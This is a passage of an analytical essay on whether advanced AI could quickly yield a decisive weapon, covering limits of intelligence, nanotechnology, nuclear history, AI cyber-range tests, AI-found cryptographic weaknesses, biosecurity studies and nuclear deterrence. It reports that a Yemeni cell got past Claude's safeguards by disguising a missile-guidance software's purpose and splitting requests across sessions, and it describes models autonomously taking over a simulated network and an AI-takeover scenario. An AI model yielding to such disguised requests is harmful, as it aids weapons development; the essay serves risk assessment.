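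Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a similar speed for biology and medicine but gave more attention to the obstacles. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his proposal that people think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. He wrote that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that hiring more pilots does not help if it has run out of planes.

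*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator by padrian2s, lists the five limits that Amodei identified. Experiments take time, some problems need new data, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist change or have to stay involved, and physical laws set absolute bounds. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits eventually. One of his examples is CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Better thinking might have removed much of that delay. His forecast still requires much faster laboratory work. If 40% of a project is physical work, a tenfold speed-up means doing that work four times as fast, even if the thinking takes no time.

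### Chaos and hard computation

Sceptics reply that greater intelligence cannot remove some limits. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger, who studied chaos for the research group AI Impacts, used the example of a pinball bouncing between discs. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the width of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the width of a disc. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that quantum uncertainty rules out perfect measurement, so parts of the future are unknowable at any level of intelligence.

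In the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader argued that people would ask a superintelligence for a plan rather than for predictions of unpredictable things, and that a good plan would not depend on such predictions. Engineers already design aircraft this way. They cannot forecast every gust, so they build a control system that corrects for gusts as they come. Chaos is therefore a much smaller obstacle to designing a machine than to forecasting next month's weather or the course of a long war, where it is a serious one.

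Hard computation is a more direct obstacle to design. An exact description of n interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence could not solve chemistry by brute force on an ordinary computer, although a quantum computer would make some of these calculations easier.

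But scientists rarely need the exact answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins without simulating every particle. Both sides can cite it, because it made a famously hard calculation unnecessary, but its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had spent about five decades measuring. No such archive exists for molecules unlike any that people have studied.

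The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has a ceiling. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes him as saying that increasing intelligence is like "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, so further improvement eventually hardly matters. He grants that individual humans have not reached the limit. In mathematics they appear to have been far from it, since AI solved many famous problems within months in 2026. Chollet could still be right about tasks such as forecasting elections, where missing information probably matters more than poor reasoning.

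### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI will change the world quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

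In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing AI methods from building useful applications and from getting people to adopt them. A laboratory may invent a method in months, but organisations need years to learn how to use it, and they move especially slowly where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI can far outperform trained people with good tools at only a few tasks outside games like chess, though mathematics has since turned out to be one of them.

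Narayanan and Kapoor's essay may be popular mainly because people would like it to be true, as oliviahelens suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, but that is no argument against it. The speed at which scientists have adopted AI is better evidence against the essay. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that daily use need not mean deep change. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

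Slow adoption also offers less protection against a new weapon than against a sudden change in the economy. Millions of firms must reorganise before a technology transforms an economy, but a single determined government could develop a weapon while others were still deciding how to use AI.

### A disputed case: molecular machines

The machines at the end of *That Alien Message* are based on a real proposal. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions to build objects almost atom by atom. His *Nanosystems* (1992) gave much more detailed designs, many of them for stiff, diamond-like parts. If Drexler was right, a superintelligence could do much of the work by calculation and would then need only a small laboratory to get started.

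Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would have to control many atoms around each reaction at once, and its manipulators, also made of atoms, would be too thick to fit into the space. They would also stick to the atoms they were carrying. He called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He also calculated that one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to build a mole of material, which for carbon is 12 grams. To make useful amounts, assemblers would have to copy themselves, and sixty doublings would turn one into about a billion billion.

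Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in living cells, build molecules precisely without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make most of the hard materials Drexler had in mind. Drexler replied that his machines would guide reactions by mechanical positioning and would not need enzymes or water. Smalley did not believe chemistry could work that way, and neither had an experiment that would settle the matter. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing might become.

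Yudkowsky brought the idea back as an AI threat. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he described an AI that orders proteins from a laboratory and uses them to build "diamondoid bacteria", which reproduce using sunlight and air and then kill everyone at once. A physicist writing as titotal looked into the research in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) and found that the field was tiny and had made very little experimental progress towards building with carbon in this way. Yudkowsky had presented his scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If the scenario is impossible, that would not refute his wider argument, but the scenario could not serve as a lower bound.

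Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that anyone can build such machines out of diamond. Protein machines are much more plausible, and AI is already useful there. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Anthropic's models now design proteins. A superintelligence trying to build the diamond version could examine far more reactions by calculation than Drexler could. It would still have to make the first tools with existing equipment, and it would need to do more experiments after each unexpected side reaction. Nobody knows how many rounds of experiments it would need, so the evidence doesn't support a confident forecast of either days or decades.

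### What scientists report so far

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work in about 33 hours, a speed-up of roughly 1.2 times. Most of the saved time went back into research, but some went on checking the AI's output. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

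About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. Under the formula, the backlog should grow when thinking speeds up more than testing does. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey may have overrepresented frequent AI users because it recruited through online panels. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tilt towards safer questions, which would make the extra output less valuable than its quantity suggests.

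AI research itself is further along. DeBardeleben cites internal OpenAI figures showing that by mid-August 2026, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday in the company's research organisation. The number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, though more computing power may explain part of the increase.

In drug development, faster early research can make little difference to when patients get a drug. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to find a biological target for treating lung scarring and a drug that acts on it, now called rentosertib. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, which it announced in early 2021. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), it reported that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, had received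 the drug on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. If a superintelligence had done those 18 months of work instantly, patients would get the drug only 18 months sooner.

A superintelligence might also find a better drug. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only a little. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many. Doctors would still have to follow those patients long enough to see whether their lungs kept scarring.

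## From scientific knowledge to a working weapon

A new weapon usually goes through six stages. Somebody discovers a principle, for instance that the nucleus of a uranium atom can split and release energy. Engineers turn the principle into a design, obtain the materials, manufacture the weapon and test it, and then someone has to deliver it to a target. The stages overlap, and engineers revise the design after a failed test.

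A superintelligence would have its greatest advantage in finding the principle and working out the design, because these stages are mostly thinking. The later stages have traditionally required mines, factories, test ranges and aircraft. As in research generally, the overall speed-up depends on how much of the work is thinking, which varies enormously between weapons.

### Where the Manhattan Project's effort went

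Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. By March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, had calculated that a bomb could be made small enough to fit in an aircraft. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, more than five years later. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project for almost three of those years, and the project's workforce peaked at about 129,000 in June 1944. According to Vincent Jones's official history *Manhattan* (1985), about two-thirds of those workers were in construction.

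By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion, which is more than $30 billion in today's money. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson broke the sum down in another official history, *The New World* (1962):

| Part of the project | Cost in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | 103 | 5% |
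| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% |

If all the research, including the bomb design, had been free, the United States would have saved less than 8% of what it spent on the bombs. The bombs also needed an aircraft that could carry them. The programme to develop and build the B-29 bomber cost about $3 billion, more than the bombs did, although most B-29s carried ordinary explosives.

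Better thinking could have saved more than the table suggests, because ignorance made the factories expensive too. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best, so the Army built plants for three of them. But thinking could not have replaced every measurement. Los Alamos had planned to use one simple design for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944 its physicists measured the first plutonium from a reactor, found that it would not work in that design, and had to reorganise the laboratory around a much harder one. Some scientists had suspected the problem earlier, but could not be sure until they had plutonium from a reactor to measure.

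In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy, in August 1949, more than four years later. Even with the description, Soviet engineers had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that spying had saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

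From 1964 to 1967, an American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design in about two and a half years. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on guarding the material, partly because even novices can design a bomb. An AI system that could do so in an afternoon would not change much for a group with no plutonium. Inventing a far cheaper way to produce plutonium would change a great deal, but somebody would still have to build the equipment and get it working.

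### Helping novices, speeding up experts and inventing

AI could help novices do what experts can already do, which would increase the number of people who could carry out an attack. It could make experts faster, which would help an existing weapons programme succeed sooner. Or it could invent something that no expert would have invented, which can catch defenders unprepared because they have never seen anything like it. Only invention could produce the weapons "we cannot even understand" mentioned in the 2014 article.

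Researchers need different evidence to show that AI helps novices, speeds up experts, or invents things experts would not have found. They can measure help for novices by giving AI to some and not others, and the speedup for experts by comparing how long the same job takes with and without it. Invention is the hardest to establish, since nobody knows what human experts would have found with another ten years. The best available sign is that AI finds something experts had searched hard for and failed to find.

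AI companies often use the word "uplift" for the difference AI makes to an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. These measures work for assessing help to novices and experts, but an attacker could score high on all three without using any new ideas.

### Software, where the design is the weapon

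A software weapon requires almost none of the physical stages, because the finished program is the weapon. Copying it costs almost nothing, and an attacker can deliver it over the internet. The attacker can also test an attack on a simulated network and get a result within hours. An AI system could therefore complete every stage by itself, whereas it would need people or robots to build a bomb.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one example on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

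AISI gave each model a computer connected to the network, but no passwords or other credentials, and asked it to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. With so few runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 78%, which would still be alarming.

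GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A model had first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network only in April.

AISI had made the test easier than a real attack in several ways, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with hacking. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work properly in the simulation, and had not installed the latest updates. The network was small, with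 no real users and none of the cloud services that most real organisations now rely on heavily.

AISI also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones, as a real attacker would have had to. The internal machines still had their own defences. AISI expects that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results, so the test may also understate some of their abilities.

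The lack of defenders may matter most. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model succeeded in all of its short tests of attacking networks and of finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored only 52% in tests of evading detection, barely above the 51% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was better than that model at breaking in. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets".

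A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Results from a simulated network fit the second criterion better than the first, which concerns real-world systems. Irregular's results are a reason for some caution even about the second, unless Irregular's fully hardened targets were much tougher than Zero Energy.

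These results are strong evidence that AI could help novices. The models received only a goal, which a person with no hacking skills could presumably have typed in if the safeguards were off. The evidence on experts is less direct because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but an expert who can hand over 15 hours of work for $168 should get more done.

It is harder to say whether the models invented anything. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier networks. That is original research in the sense that nobody had given them the answer, but a skilled human team might have found the same routes with enough time.

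### Breaking the mathematics of encryption

Cryptography provides better evidence of invention. Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that people believe are extremely hard, and specialists spend years trying to solve them before anyone relies on their difficulty. An AI system that finds a weakness has therefore often succeeded where experts failed.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two attacks on an old form of RSA that uses 1024-bit keys, which are based on numbers about 309 digits long. RSA is widely used, and its security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with human cryptographers found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with fewer resources. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that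 keys of 2048 bits or more remain safe.

US government standards have ruled out 1024-bit keys for new signatures since 2014, so the findings mainly threaten organisations that never replaced old equipment. Cryptographers already expected such keys to be broken eventually. The methods were new, but humans guided the agents, and the result was that a known danger took fewer resources to carry out. This looks more like speeding up experts than inventing a new weapon.

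Anthropic had reported a more surprising result in July. Its Claude Mythos Preview model found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, notes that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000. Its attack on the smallest test version cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from consideration as a new US standard.

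The human operator only managed the project and had no particularly relevant expertise in cryptography, according to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, a LessWrong post. The HAWK result is therefore unusually clear evidence of invention, because specialists had looked for a weakness and a model found it with little expert help. It also suggests that novices could produce such results if they have access to the model and can afford the computing.

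Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a second result, an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. A cryptographer wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the two results were "very different in quality". Neither result affected any system in use. Researchers often attack weakened ciphers to learn how large the full version's safety margin is, and such attacks may never work on the full version.

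Birch concluded in October that AI had made some progress in breaking cryptography, "but not yet where it matters most". That conclusion was out of date by 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed and programmers cannot fix them by correcting a few lines of code.

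The two companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They had told the US government but withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the models did or how close the findings are to a usable attack. An attacker might still need a lot of computing power and a way to intercept the messages. But the findings concern cryptography that people use, unlike the HAWK result, and two companies made them independently, so a third could probably do the same.

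Defending against such an attack takes far longer than copying it. Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing to move their systems to the new standards and expect to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Organisations with less money and fewer engineers will presumably take longer. An adversary who has already recorded their encrypted messages could read them later.

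### Biology and chemistry

Biological and chemical weapons take less physical work to build than nuclear bombs but more than software. They need no factory on the scale of Oak Ridge, and living organisms copy themselves. But someone still has to obtain materials, do delicate laboratory work and deliver the weapon, and testing is slow and dangerous for the people doing it.

Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even large state programmes struggled with this. When the Soviet Union moved production of one weapon to a new site, it needed specialists from the old site and years of further work because written instructions were not enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts at biological attacks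 failed, and its scientists had great difficulty producing and releasing a nerve agent (Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues, *Aum Shinrikyo*, 2011). The cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, far fewer than a well-made weapon might have killed.

AI has made some of the design work much easier. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022) describes how a small company used its drug-discovery software to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours, the program listed 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic.

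The experiment alarmed many people at the time, and it showed that the same software could serve opposite purposes. But the company made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would have been as toxic as predicted, or whether a chemist could have made them in useful amounts. Aum Shinrikyo's difficulties came after it had chosen a poison, so a longer list of poisons would not have helped it much.

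In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King, Driscoll, Li and colleagues used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these differed considerably from any known natural virus.

This was invention of a kind, since no biologist had written those genomes. But the models started from the pattern of one very small, thoroughly studied virus, and experts guided the work throughout. About 5% of the designs worked, and the designers could not have known which ones without building them. Once they had built a virus, they could see within hours whether it killed bacteria in a dish. No such quick test exists for a weapon meant to spread among people.

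AI design can also get around one obstacle to obtaining materials, the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and helped develop updates that caught most of them.

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be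 due to chance.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because almost everyone in both groups failed to finish. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled results suggest that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and the models of December 2026 are far more capable. The result is a reason not to assume that a model with expert knowledge turns its users into experts, but it is not a reliable guide to what current models can do.

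Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds. The lower one roughly covers help with existing chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one covers help with inventing new ones. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with this judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

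Anthropic made these judgements about its own models, and it may treat a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out. Reaching the lower threshold is therefore weaker evidence than a trial in which novices succeeded. Still, people are already trying to use AI to develop weapons. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September review of misuse included unnamed people researching how to make biological weapons deadlier.

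AI has clearly sped up experts' work in biological design. The evidence that it helps novices in the laboratory is weak and out of date, and there is no public evidence that it has invented a new biological or chemical weapon.

### Missiles

The September review also described the clearest known case of a group using AI to develop conventional weapons. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen with three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The security technologist Schneier (2026) quotes the company's account at length in *Using AI for Weapons Development*.

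The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers to work on the software that steers and stabilises a missile in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing that code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the cell got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions.

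Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had produced a usable weapon. The cell did test a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, because within hours members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) reports that the company banned the accounts after detecting them. Anthropic did not name the users, but the Houthi movement controls much of northern Yemen. Hazam al-Assad, a member of its political bureau, told El Deeb that it would be "unreasonable and illogical" for the group to rely on open sources to develop weapons. The Houthis already had a range of drones and missiles, so they plausibly had other sources of expertise, but that does not show who used the accounts.

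Besides software, the cell's missile needed an engine, a body, fuel, sensors and somewhere to launch, and Claude could supply none of these. It could fill a gap in the team and shorten the time between tests, but each new test still needed another rocket.

It is uncertain how much difference the AI made. Schneier saw the case as an example of AI spreading expertise more widely and told readers to expect more of it. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on his blog, compared the phone-based guidance system to a group project for second-year undergraduates. If he is right, the cell could have managed without AI by recruiting a few students, although getting access to Claude may be easier in a war zone than finding students.

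Either way, the cell was not inventing anything, since guided rockets, ballistic missiles and hypersonic gliders already existed and engineers understand how they work. The cell used AI to replace specialists it lacked, and the only known result was a failed test. Anthropic says that all the misuse in the review, except for one case of illicit copying, involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the cell's results do not show how much its strongest models could help.

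## Whether a new weapon could decide a conflict

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after July 1945, but in that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States later lost wars against far less advanced forces in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Opponents may have defences that stop a superior weapon, reserves that let them fight on after it hits them, or a means of retaliation that deters its use. A new weapon threatens everyone's control over their own future only if it overcomes all of these.

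Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to decide a conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination".

RAND, an American research organisation that helped to shape nuclear strategy in the Cold War, uses the less sweeping term "wonder weapon". In February 2025 its researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five security problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cause, starting with the sudden appearance of a decisive wonder weapon. Mitre presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee in March. His example, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), is a system so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defences that a single attack leaves the enemy unable to hack back. The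 enemy might still have missiles, so a wonder weapon could decide a regional war without giving its owner control of the world.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, for example by wrecking their power grids with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also be able to overcome nuclear deterrence. Since only nine states have nuclear weapons, subnuclear dominance would be enough to subdue most countries, unless a nuclear-armed ally were willing to protect them.

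RAND does not predict that a wonder weapon will appear. Mitre told the senators that AGI was plausible but that its pace was "uncertain and hotly debated". He added that in past military innovation, adopting a technology well had mattered more than inventing it first. That is a reason to doubt that a surprise invention would decide a conflict by itself.

RAND has also run exercises in which players advise the US president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which China starts a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and then an American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to get AGI would keep its lead. Those who thought it would were more willing to take aggressive measures, even ones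 that could destabilise relations with China.

### Disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are the most powerful means of retaliation, so an obvious test of whether a new weapon could be decisive is whether it could prevent nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI would probably not eliminate this capability, and they explained their reasons at length on an 80,000 Hours podcast.

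A first striker would have to destroy the other side's weapons, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles launched in retaliation. It would probably try all three at once.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from sensors that detect a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes. But the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and the defender can confuse the search by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

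The attacker also has to find every submarine, because one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. To have a 99% chance of sinking them all, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each.

Russia and China also have missiles on large lorries that move between hiding places. AI should help more with finding these, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. If AI narrows down where a launcher might be, the attacker also needs fewer warheads to be sure of hitting it. The defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

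Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to disrupt a nuclear command system. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, and governments put enormous effort into backups. An attacker could not test its code on the real network without risking discovery. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was gone.

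The attacker would then have to stop any missiles that survived. These travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, reach their targets within half an hour, and are accompanied by decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy put the cost of one proposed American shield at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and said it might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so a president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's prediction that there would be no nuclear retaliation.

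Theorists and policymakers disagree about whether a nuclear first strike would have to destroy every enemy weapon. Most academic theorists think it would, since even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. American policymakers have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that the ability to limit the damage is worth having. On that view, AI could make a first strike more tempting well before it could prevent retaliation.

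In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon also expects deterrence to survive. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI that made its owner vastly richer would not change this. A country with a perfect missile shield would still be vulnerable to bombs smuggled in the way drugs are. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines into Lake Baikal.

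Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, although he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems. This is a serious gap in his argument, because social manipulation is on Bostrom's list of superpowers, and influencing a few leaders would be far easier than the mass persuasion that Fearon dismisses as fanciful.

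### If AI makes weapons cheap

Pimpale (2026) replies in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rivals still paid the old prices for their missiles.

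His example is a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, an opponent can bankrupt anyone who tries to build a shield, just by adding more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the shield would become the better investment. But the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and the shield would still have to deal with cheap decoys.

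Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's evidence. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 31% and 51% of their money on building and launching rockets and the rest on research, development and administration. If AI did all the research, development and administration for nothing, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing, and some of it could, because component prices include research costs too. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing and can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

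Rivals would also see the satellites and interceptors going up and have time to respond. Winter-Levy is more worried about progress that rivals cannot see, such as a sudden improvement in analysing data that a country already collects. If AI improves faster than rivals can adapt, a "window of vulnerability" opens. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, though it never became good enough for a disarming strike. Lalwani accepts that their conclusion might change if AI went from human-level to far beyond it within months.

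Governments may also do dangerous things because they fear such a window. A country that doubts its deterrent may let lower-ranking officers launch missiles, or plan to launch on the first warning of an attack. Both make retaliation more certain but also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

### When defenders have AI too

The attacker Pimpale describes has a large lead in AI, and would lose much of its advantage if its rivals had comparable systems. Fearon notes that an AI that finds flaws in an enemy's software can also find them in its owner's, so the owner can fix them. On land, he expects AI to favour the defender, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting make them easier to hit. An army that suspects an enemy has hacked its computers may also hesitate to start a complicated operation.

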